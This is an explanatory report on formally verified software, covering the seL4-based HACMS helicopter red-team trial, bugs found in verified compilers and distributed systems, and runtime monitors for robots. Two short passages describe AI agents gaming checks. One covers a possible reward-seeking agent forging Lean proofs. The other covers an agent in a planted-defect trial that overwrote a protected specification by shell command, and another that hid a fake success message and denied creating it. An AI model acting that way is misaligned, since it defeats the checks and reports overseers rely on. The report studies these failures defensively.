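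The security argument doesn't require anyone to examine the Linux system, because its camera software, whatever it does, has no channel to the CAN driver and no access to the memory that holds the keys. The cryptography component does have to be correct, because if it accepted a forged command, seL4 would deliver that command to the flight computer. The argument also assumes that attackers cannot guess the key, and it doesn't cover jamming or flooding of the radio link.

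### The helicopter's retrofit and the flight of February 2017

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with some support from the researchers. Its original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and its flight computer ran another 20,000 lines of C. Rewriting everything was not feasible, so the engineers moved the mission software onto seL4 in steps.

They began by putting the whole existing system, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of the kernel. This did not improve security by itself, because an attacker who broke into any part of the old system could still reach the rest. But it let them divide the system later without first making it run on a new kernel.

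They then split the software between two virtual machines, one for communication with the ground station and one for camera-based navigation, and wrote a separate component for the network that both used. The channels between these components had to be as narrow as possible, because an attacker could exploit any message that one accepts from another. Finer divisions give stronger isolation but require more engineering work and more communication.

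Next they took the mission manager, the cryptography and the ground link out of Linux and rewrote them in Ivory as components running directly on seL4. The camera and WiFi stayed in a virtual machine. The network component was ordinary C, partly from an existing library. An attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets, but the packets were encrypted, so altered ones would not pass as authorised commands.

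The final step was to work out what assurance the assembled system had. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* identifies the camera's virtual machine as the weakest part. On the helicopter, unlike in the simplified quadcopter design, the mission manager uses data from the camera software, so it must validate that data. Validation can reject an impossible position, but it is much less likely to catch a false one that looks plausible.

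In February 2017 the helicopter took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew around nearby hills while under cyberattack. Someone had plugged a compromised maintenance device into the USB socket that normally held a drive for logging data. The device injected a virus designed to spread from the logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The camera software was also malicious, to simulate a supplier that had tampered with its product. It tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to send it into a simulated no-fly zone.

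The Red Team had all the code and documentation, and root access to the camera's virtual machine. Its attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. (According to DARPA's case study, two test pilots were on board during the in-flight attack.)

### What had been proved

Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the researchers proved for the whole quadcopter after the first phase. Its software was memory-safe, it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The last property sets no deadline, so a quadcopter that took ten seconds to obey a stop command would still satisfy it.

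The tools for checking properties of a whole aircraft analyzed a model of its architecture. In one of them, AGREE, an engineer writes a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A model checker then tries to prove that if every component satisfies its contract, the whole system satisfies its own. For the helicopter, the team used AGREE to verify that a ground station without sufficient permission could not control the aircraft. Such a proof assumes that each component satisfies its contract. Engineers have to establish that separately, and Cofer and colleagues accept testing as one way to do so.

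Much of the software had no proof of correctness. Ivory guaranteed that a component would not corrupt memory, but not that it would behave correctly. DARPA's case study reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods", but for most of those lines the phrase should be read in this weaker sense. The team also left unverified most of Trusted Build, the tool that generated the system image and its configuration from the architecture model. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. That reasoning is sensible for attacks, but a bug in VxWorks could still cause a crash without one.

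Even the kernel's proofs did not fully cover these aircraft. The quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor, which requires seL4's hypervisor mode. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the proofs for that mode in 2018 covered only functional correctness, and the integrity and confidentiality theorems did not extend to it. The Red Team therefore appears to have attacked a configuration for which nobody had proved isolation. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept an x86 processor, nobody had proved even that the kernel's C code was correct on it, because all the proofs current in 2018 were for Arm.

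The tools also did not provide an overall proof of system security, and the connection between the kernel theorems and the security analysis remained informal, as *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges. DARPA's statement that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition is stronger than these proofs support.

### HACMS as an experiment

The Red Team knew the design as well as its makers did and had root access to Linux, so it did not have to break in first. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, it judged that the vehicles could withstand most kinds of attack "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". It identified no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the formally verified components. This is an impressive result for a research prototype, and good evidence that verified components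 are useful in practice.

It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from proof, because the researchers changed so many things at once. They added authentication to a quadcopter that had none, rewrote its code in a safer language, replaced its processor, divided its software into components and put a verified kernel underneath. The attackers had originally hijacked the quadcopter through an unencrypted link, and unproved authentication would probably have stopped them. A memory-safe language can prevent many of the memory errors they used to get into the helicopter, and isolation can contain the rest.

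The proof of the kernel matters most when attackers already have root access to Linux. But a well-made unverified microkernel with the same partitions might also have withstood six weeks of attacks. Separating the effect of the proof from that of the partitions would have required the Red Team to attack a second quadcopter with the same architecture and Ivory code but an unverified kernel. No published account of HACMS describes such a trial.

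The rebuilt vehicles also received years of attention that the originals did not. Cofer and colleagues describe the Red Team as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the developers could fix them in the next version. Most software would become harder to attack after several rounds of attacks and fixes, even without proofs.

The detailed results concern two aircraft. DARPA paid for both, and the accounts come from the programme's managers, its developers and DARPA itself. The results from the later stages are more persuasive than a single success would be, because the same approach worked on a hobby quadcopter and on a helicopter whose software had originally been developed without it. DARPA also reports that participants in a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON failed to break into the drone, and DARPA (2025) repeats the claim that the system has "yet to be successfully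 hacked". The strength of this evidence depends on how many capable people have tried, and few can have had access to an experimental military helicopter.

The trials measured only resistance to intrusion. They did not test the aircraft's autonomy, such as whether the helicopter would choose a safe route or recognise an obstacle. Under the programme's assumptions, an aircraft that obeyed an authorised command to fly into a hillside would have behaved correctly. The geofence was the closest thing to a safety guarantee about movement, but it relied on position sensors that were assumed to be correct under HACMS.

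HACMS persuaded its sponsor and other parts of the US government of its value. Fisher notes that a US defence authorisation act directed the defence department to study methods from the programme. The researchers also worked with military teams on ground robots, satellites and other systems, but some of this work produced only a report on which HACMS tools might help.

### Designing for security in CASE

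The helicopter's engineers had to work out for themselves where to divide the old software. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to provide tools for that kind of decision, so that engineers could design resistance to attack into a system from the start. The team that had led the HACMS air work also led CASE, now as Collins Aerospace, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* (2025).

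*Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) describes the Collins tools, which were called BriefCASE. An engineer starts with a model of the system's architecture. The tools analyse it for vulnerabilities, generate security requirements and transform the architecture to meet them. If a navigation component accepts messages from an untrusted radio, for example, the engineer might place a filter between the two that discards malformed messages. BriefCASE could also synthesise high-assurance components from formal specifications, generate the code that connects everything, and build the result for seL4.

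CASE used Coq and CakeML for synthesis (Cofer, 2024, *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*). A verified compiler translates the source of these components into machine code, which was not the case for the Ivory components of HACMS. This method is close to the one proposed for the clamp controller, and it suits filters and monitors particularly well because they are small and their rules are exact. It does not help with a large camera program, which still has to run untrusted behind the filters and monitors. Collins demonstrated the finished tools in Huntsville, Alabama, but neither Hardin nor Cofer reports an attack trial like those on the helicopter.

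### PROVERS and INSPECTA

HACMS and CASE still relied heavily on specialists. Through its current programme, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), DARPA is trying to make the tools usable by ordinary product engineers, who would write and maintain verified software as part of their normal work. Collins leads one of the programme's projects, INSPECTA, with DornerWorks, Proofcraft (the seL4 proof company) and several universities.

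INSPECTA's method again starts with contracts in an architecture model. Suppose a planner guarantees never to request a speed above 15 metres per second, and the flight software guarantees stable flight for any request up to 20. A tool can confirm that these contracts are compatible without analysing either component's code. Another tool, HAMR, translates the contracts into preconditions and postconditions for the components' code in Rust, a memory-safe language. The verifier Verus then uses a solver to prove that the code meets them. This proof addresses the weakness in HACMS that nobody had to prove a component kept its contract. With seL4 underneath and further proofs that the generated code corresponds to the model, the team wants evidence for every step from requirements to machine code.

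The main target is RapidEdge, the Collins mission software for groups of small military drones. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) reported that RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones. One real computer board ran seL4, and other machines imitated the aircraft and their payloads. RapidEdge needs more than one processor core, so two of its applications have to run outside the board until seL4's multicore support is ready.

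Boeing first put the helicopter's unmodified software into one virtual machine, but most of the security benefit came from later steps. In an abstract for the INSPECTA project, Cofer describes similar later steps, including dividing the mission software into several virtual machines and separate critical components, and porting some of it to Rust. Planned additions include a firewall and a monitor of the software's behaviour.

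The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describe HAMR generating runtime monitors that check contracts while a system operates, and report that the INSPECTA team is applying HAMR to RapidEdge. By 2026, Galois had also used CN, a tool that matured considerably during PROVERS, to verify an existing C driver for an Ethernet device in a deployed system. Drivers are a significant gap in the assurance of seL4 systems, so this is useful progress, but the proof relies on a model of the device reconstructed from its datasheet and on simplified stand-ins for seL4's calls. RapidEdge can also run on 64-bit Arm processors. The kernel's security proofs for those processors now cover guest operating systems, unlike the proofs available to HACMS.

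The team is also trying to automate the writing of contracts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the written requirements for the temperature controller of an infant incubator. Codex worked for more than half an hour without completing a single block of contracts. The researchers then extracted rules for translating English into contracts from examples that had already passed verification, and had verifiers send errors back to the agent to fix. With these changes, it produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. In a second experiment, the agent took under 20 minutes to repair application code so that it passed every check.

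These results come from one small, well-known example, which was also the source of the rules. The before and after runs were recorded with different versions of the model. A person still has to judge whether the contracts express what the English requirements meant. Tahat and colleagues list Rust code on seL4 and the DornerWorks drone platform as their next steps.

DARPA's leaders are more confident than this record warrants. Daigle (2025) reports in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* that the agency's deputy director announced "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era" at a meeting with the defence industry in June 2025. Fisher, by then director of the office responsible for this work, called the tools ready for widespread adoption and offered defence companies seed funding to try them. A year later, Cofer wrote in an abstract for CAV's workshop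 *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that big technology companies were using formal methods at scale but that companies building defence and aerospace systems still faced barriers.

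## Bugs found in verified software

The HACMS trials tested whole vehicles, so it is hard to tell which defences stopped an attack. Researchers who test one verified program at a time can trace each bug to the proved code, the specification, the unverified code around the program, the verification tools or the model of the machine. The number of bugs in each indicates what the proof achieved and which of its assumptions failed.

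### Random programs for C compilers

Testing a compiler normally requires knowing the correct output of every test program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this by comparing compilers with one another. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different checksum from the rest, its compiler probably had a bug. The comparison works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer.

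Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without reporting an error.

That includes CompCert. Six of its bugs produced wrong code and lay in the front end, which nobody had verified at the time. One affected a function that returned the value of

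```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's translation returned 0. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold that number. The model set no limit on it because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers. It did, so no wrong program ran. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes but do not say where they occurred.

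CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, in about six CPU-years of testing. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle end, the part that transforms and optimises the program, but the researchers found none in CompCert's, which its developers had proved correct.

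### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it keeps working if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to agree on the order of changes, and programmers often get these protocols wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, verified with Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Coq. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, disturbing the network and the disk while the servers ran, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

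Eleven of these were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a whole request, and failed when only part of one had arrived. It also deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A client could put a line break into a request and make the server execute it as two commands. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. The clamp controller needs similar code to read its sensor, and no proof about the controller's function would detect a message that this code had only half read.

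Another of the 11 bugs caused a crash in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function collects the log entries that a server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When more than 500,000 entries were missing, the calls used up the memory reserved for them. The proof assumed that this memory could not run out.

Two bugs were in specifications. Clients of a replicated system often resend a request if they get no answer, and IronFleet's code made sure that the server executed it only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the safeguard. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in an example program repeated the condition of the branch containing it, so it could never fail.

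The remaining three were in IronFleet's verification tools, and two of them together made the build tool accept any program, even one containing a false assertion. The solver could not start because its package contained incompatible libraries. The verifier still printed that it had found no errors, followed by a message that the solver had died. The build tool stopped reading after the first message, so it reported that verification had succeeded and built the program.

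Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, although they looked for them specifically during a study that took more than eight months. In four unverified systems in ordinary use, they counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs that users and developers reported in one year.

### A compression library proved in Lean

AI systems have made it much easier to hunt for bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent, Claude, had a weekend to attack lean-zip, a compression library that ten other agents had written and proved in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Claude received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not discover that the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers,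 programs that feed software many varied inputs, for about 19 hours and 105 million executions.

It found two bugs. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could have a listed size of several exabytes when unpacked, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, as the product did in the clamp example. The program then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean released until then had this bug.

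Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but the theorems only partly explain this. The unproved archive reader had none either, because the Lean language prevents most such errors. The fuzzers were also poorly suited to finding violations of the theorem, which is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. That theorem is weak by itself, since a program that "compressed" a file by leaving it unchanged would satisfy it.

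### A disproof that Lean accepted

Bugs in a proof checker are potentially much worse, since they can undermine every proof it has accepted. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.) The proof was a forgery that exploited a missing test in Lean's proof checker, called the kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. The Lean developers had a fix in a test version within four days of Kumar's publication.

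The forgery requires a malicious program that runs inside Lean while it builds the project, so an honest author is very unlikely to produce such a proof by accident. But a dishonest author might write one, as might an AI agent rewarded for every accepted proof. Lean's manual recommends using a separately written checker in such cases, but one such checker, Nanoda, also accepted the Collatz forgery. According to Brossard, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura expects more such incidents because AI systems are very good at exploiting these bugs.

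### Checkers built by AI agents

Verus, the Rust verifier that INSPECTA uses, relies on the solver Z3 and has no small proof checker. If Z3 reports that the formulas Verus generated from a program have no counterexample, Verus accepts the program without producing a proof that anyone could inspect.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build a remedy. The agents extended Z3 to write a certificate for each such answer, listing the steps that justify it. They also wrote programs to check the certificates, and proved some of these checkers correct in Isabelle/HOL and others with Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages. Three of the packages were checkers from the same project and the other 17 were Philipp's own examples,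 so this result does not show how well the method would work on other people's software.

The agents made mistakes that their own tests missed. To confirm that Verus sends Z3 the right queries, they had to define the meaning of Verus's intermediate language in Isabelle/HOL. Other agents reviewed this definition six times, looking for concrete counterexamples, and four of the reviews found faults, although the original agents' validation program reported complete success every time. In one case, a reviewer wrote a file that two of the programs split into words differently, so that a false claim passed both of them. The agents repaired the fault, then compared the two programs on two million further inputs and found no disagreement.

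Mutation testing exposed two other weaknesses. In this method, a tester deliberately introduces a small fault and checks whether any test or proof fails. Of 18 faulty versions of one parser, 15 passed the agents' tests, and three of those could have let false claims through. One of the three confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Reviewers found no such fault in the real parser, but the tests would not have revealed one. The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 faulty versions.

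The other weakness was in a verified checker. A version with the commands for reporting acceptance and rejection swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It passed because the proof covered only the checker's decision, not how the checker reported it. The agents extended the proof, and Verus then rejected all 23 faulty versions of this kind. The few lines that print the verdict remain unproved.

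Philipp also used mutation to measure how tightly the proofs constrained the code. Of 492 altered versions that compiled, verification rejected 396, or about 80 percent. Ten of the other 96 behaved exactly like the original, and another 32 only rejected more certificates than they should, which the specification allows. Even a checker that rejected every certificate would meet the specification, just as a vehicle that never moves would meet a requirement never to drive into anything.

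In another trial, Philipp planted defects to see which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The unverified tools that restricted the agents had six gaps. For example, they stopped an agent from editing a protected specification in the usual way, but not from overwriting it with a shell command. The repaired tools stopped every planted defect, although the repairs had been written with those defects in mind. One attacking agent changed the printing code so that a hidden setting would make it print a success message, and the agent then reported that it had created nothing.

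Almost all the agents ran on the same model, so a reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agent whose work it reviewed. Philipp acknowledges this, and also that the account describes a single run of the process.

The bugs the project found in other people's tools are easier to confirm, and the maintainers of several tools have since fixed them. drat-trim, a widely used checker for solvers' proofs, interpreted numbers with a leading zero as octal. One formula required variable 8 to be true and variable 10, written as 010, to be false. drat-trim applied both conditions to variable 8 and confirmed a contradiction that did not exist. A new solver called Sundance received the condition x = 1, an instruction to discard that condition, and then x = 2. It ignored the instruction, reported that the problem had no solution, and produced a proof. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof,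 because x cannot equal both 1 and 2, but the actual problem no longer included x = 1.

Certificates cannot detect every error in Verus either. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that first translates the Rust program. Each lets an ordinary program pass verification with a false postcondition. Z3 solves the resulting query correctly, and the certificate is valid, but the query no longer matches the program.

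### Whether proof removed the bugs

Sorted by location, the bugs in the three studies of finished software look like this (leaving out CompCert's crashes):

| Software | Proved code | Specification | Unverified surroundings | Verification tools | Machine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 or 1 | 2 | 10 or 11 | 3 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

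The first column is nearly empty partly by definition. If a proof is valid and the program still fails, the fault must be in something the proof assumed. Ringer and colleagues write that Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, which is true only if the impossible PowerPC instructions are counted as a fault in the processor model and not in the verified code that generated them. Verdi's stack overflow is the uncertain entry in the table for the same reason. The distinction matters little to a user whose server has crashed, and Huang and colleagues avoid calling any program "bug-free".

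A better test is whether similar software without proofs has bugs in the same places. For CompCert, it clearly does, since all the other compilers tested the same way had middle-end bugs. GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert, but size is unlikely to explain why CompCert was the only one of so many compilers without such bugs.

The evidence on protocols is weaker. If the proofs had no effect and protocol bugs made up 12 in 555 of all bugs in the verified systems too, the chance of finding none among the 11 implementation bugs would be 79 percent. But most of the 555 were in storage and management software, much of which the verified systems lacked. Among bugs in protocols, communication, recovery and logging alone, the share is 12 in 58, which lowers the chance to about 8 percent. The calculation is rough because one set of bugs came from users' reports and the other from a deliberate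 search. Still, the lower figure and the eight months of searching make it less likely that finding no protocol bugs was luck.

Most of the bugs in the table could have occurred without verification. It left them in the assumptions, rather than moving them there as people sometimes conclude from such results. Verdi's developers, for example, would have had to write the code that reads requests from the network even without a proof, and could have made the same mistake. The bugs in IronFleet's verification tools are different, because they could give developers confidence in a program that nobody had really verified.

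Testing can target the parts where the remaining bugs are likely to be. Fonseca and colleagues observe that the specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools usually amount to a few hundred lines. They built a set of tests for these parts alone, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. Bugs in these small parts can still be serious. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, in systems meant to keep running when something fails. seL4's 2026 cache bug, which lay in one of the kernel's stated assumptions, was also rated critical.

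None of these studies compares proof with other ways of spending the same money. In a sceptical message to the system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) asks which technique produces the most reliable software for given resources. Answering that would require one team to verify a system, another to spend the same effort testing and reviewing a similar one, and a third to search both for bugs.

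### What a clean result means

A search that finds no bugs is evidence only about the kinds of input it tried. Csmith's programs in 2011 contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. Six CPU-years of testing with such programs is therefore no evidence that CompCert correctly translates a flight controller that uses floating-point arithmetic. Comparing compilers' results would also miss an error that all the compilers made, although Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

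Large numbers of tests can be misleading too. Fuzzing lean-zip with 105 million inputs found no memory errors in its own code, but fuzzers do not sample independently, so this result does not put a statistical limit on how often errors occur. Even with independent random samples, it would imply only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about three such inputs in 100 million cause a memory error, and an attacker needs only one. Some failures also need a long history that a short test will never produce, such as when a Verdi server falls half a million requests behind.

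## From correct code to safe motion

Testing a self-driving car poses the same statistical problem as fuzzing a compression library. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars kill less often than human drivers. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Any change to the code would invalidate the evidence.

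A proof could avoid this problem, but it would have to be about where the car goes. The theorems about the clamp controller concern only the range and sign of its commands, and seL4's theorems concern memory and messages. None of them covers walls, the car's speed or its brakes, so a program can meet its specification and still steer the car into a wall. To rule that out, engineers have to prove a theorem about the program and a model of the vehicle together.

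### How much room a car needs

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds, and each time it either brakes or accelerates until the next run. It can safely accelerate for one more cycle only if the car could still stop in time afterwards.

Let v be the current speed, A the greatest acceleration, and b the deceleration that the brakes can always provide. In one cycle the car covers at most εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from a speed w takes w/b seconds at an average speed of w/2, so it takes a distance of w²/(2b). The car therefore needs

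εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

Expanding the square turns the last term into v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2), which gives the condition

distance ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only under this condition. They require the distance to be strictly greater because a robot with exactly this much room could stop in contact with the obstacle.

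At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 40 + 1.4 × 2.01 = 42.8 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², it needs 70.0 metres.

Suppose the road is wet, the controller still uses b = 5, and the obstacle is 43 metres away. The controller accelerates for one more cycle, which leaves a gap of 41 metres and a speed of 20.2 m/s. It then brakes, but stopping would take 68 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 12.7 m/s. The proof that the car will stop in time is still valid, but it applies only if the car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, which this car cannot do on the wet road.

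The theorem holds for every positive value of the braking deceleration b, so wet roads don't require a new proof. But engineers have to choose a value that the tyres, brakes and road will always deliver, and only measurements of real roads can justify that choice. If they choose 3, the car will keep 27 metres more distance than it needs on a dry road, and it may still slide on ice. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification can show that a model is free of bugs, but not that it is realistic.

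The condition also depends on ε. If the controller runs late, the car may accelerate for longer than the proof allows. seL4's isolation theorems don't rule this out, so the safety argument must also assume that the operating system runs the controller on time.

### Proofs that combine programs and physics

A controller acts at separate moments, while the vehicle's position changes continuously in between. A model that includes both is called a hybrid system. In differential dynamic logic, engineers write such a model as a program that may contain differential equations, and they prove theorems about it in a tool named KeYmaera X. (Mitsch and colleagues used its predecessor, KeYmaera.)

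Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give a small example, a robot in a corridor. It moves so slowly that the model lets it change speed instantly. Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and V is the top speed:

```
ctrl:   either  check that d ≥ εV, then set v to any value from 0 to V
        or      set v to 0
        then    set the timer t to 0
plant:  d' = −v  and  t' = 1,  for as long as t ≤ ε
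```

"Plant" is the control engineer's word for the physical side of a system, and d' = −v means that the distance shrinks at the rate v. The theorem is

d ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

The star repeats the control cycle any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A robot that starts on the right side of the obstacle therefore never passes through it, whatever speeds the controller chooses.

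As with any loop, the proof needs an invariant, and d ≥ 0 is sufficient. If the controller stops the robot, d does not change. If the controller drives, d is at least εV at the start of the cycle, and so at least εv. The quantity d − v(ε − t) is therefore at least zero when t = 0, and it stays constant during the cycle because d and v(ε − t) both fall at the rate v. So throughout the cycle d is at least v(ε − t), which is never negative while t ≤ ε.

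This argument never solves the differential equation, which makes little difference here but matters for vehicles that turn and accelerate, whose equations can be hard to solve. According to Bohrer and colleagues, KeYmaera X typically completes proofs about models like theirs automatically once someone supplies the invariants. The survey *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists larger KeYmaera proofs about the European train control system, aircraft that avoid each other by flying a roundabout, and an industrial system for preventing mid-air collisions. All of these are proofs about models, so, as with the wet road, they may not hold for the real system where it differs from the model.

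Obstacles that move make it harder to say what safety means, because another vehicle can always ram a robot that is standing still in a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive safety, which requires only that the robot never be moving when a collision happens. It assumes a maximum speed for the obstacles. A robot with this property could still stop directly in front of a cyclist. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop as well, which is more than

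V²/(2b) + τV

where V, b and τ are now the obstacle's greatest speed, braking power and reaction time. For a cyclist at 5 m/s who brakes at 2.5 m/s² after one second, the robot must leave more than 10 metres. The stronger guarantee assumes more about other people, in this case that the cyclist's brakes work and that the cyclist is paying attention.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety properties. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections while obeying the rules.

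### Controllers that overshoot

Even in open space, a controller that issues correct commands can steer badly. Without the clamp, if the vehicle turned by 2.5 times its remaining heading error in each cycle, an error of 4 degrees would become −6, then 9, then −13.5. Every command would have the right sign, as the sign theorem requires, but the vehicle would swing further each time.

Control engineers rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Proofs that a loop ends use a similar decreasing quantity. If each cycle multiplies the error x by a fixed number a, then x² is a Lyapunov function whenever a is between −1 and 1, because its next value is a²x². In the example, a is −1.5, so x² grows with each cycle.

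Araiza-Illan, Eder and Richards (2014), in *Formal Verification of Control Systems' Properties with Theorem Proving*, translated a system of this form from Simulink, a graphical tool that many control engineers use, into formulas for a solver. The solver could then confirm that x² falls when a = 0.9. The number a depends on both the controller and the vehicle's response to it, so the result assumes engineers have measured this response correctly.

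Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2013), in *From Design to Implementation*, went further and carried a stability argument from a Simulink diagram down to generated C code. Their tool annotates the C code, and Frama-C and the proof assistant PVS check the annotations. They applied the method to a laboratory helicopter and to a controller for an unmanned F/A-18. The automatic version handles only linear controllers, with limits on their output like the clamp's. It proves only that the controller's own variables stay within fixed bounds as long as its inputs do. This doesn't establish safe flight, because whether the inputs stay within bounds depends on the aircraft and the air around it.

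### From a proved model to a monitored robot

The theorem about the corridor robot does not apply directly to a real robot, because the real robot's software may choose speeds that the model forbids and its surroundings may not follow the model's equations. Bohrer and colleagues built VeriPhy to address both problems. It turns a model proved in KeYmaera X into machine code that wraps an untrusted controller and checks it in every cycle.

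The checks are runtime monitors, and VeriPhy derives them from the model together with a proof that they are sufficient. For the corridor robot, the controller monitor accepts a proposed speed v⁺ if

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

Otherwise it sets the speed to zero. After the robot has moved, the plant monitor compares the new sensor readings d⁺ and t⁺ with the model:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

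Suppose a robot has a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a control cycle of 0.2 seconds, and is 30 centimetres from an obstacle. If the untrusted controller commands 0.8 m/s, the monitor stops the robot. If it commands 0.4 m/s, the robot drives. A tenth of a second later the distance should be 26 centimetres, but the plant monitor accepts any reading of at least 4 centimetres, since the robot still could not reach the obstacle before its next decision. The tolerance is necessary because sensor readings never match an equation exactly. A reading of 2 centimetres, perhaps because someone pushed a box towards the robot, fails the check.

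According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), one of the two monitors in the generated code corrects the controller's actions, while the other only flags departures from the physical model. Once the model is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees that stopping the robot is safe, so VeriPhy leaves recovery to unverified code.

A plant monitor would not have saved the car on the wet road. While the car accelerates, its motion doesn't show how well it can brake. In the first cycle of braking, its speed falls by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5, and a monitor with a sensitive enough sensor could detect the difference. But by then the car needs 68 metres to stop and has only 41. An assumption like this one has to be checked earlier, for instance with a sensor that measures the road's grip.

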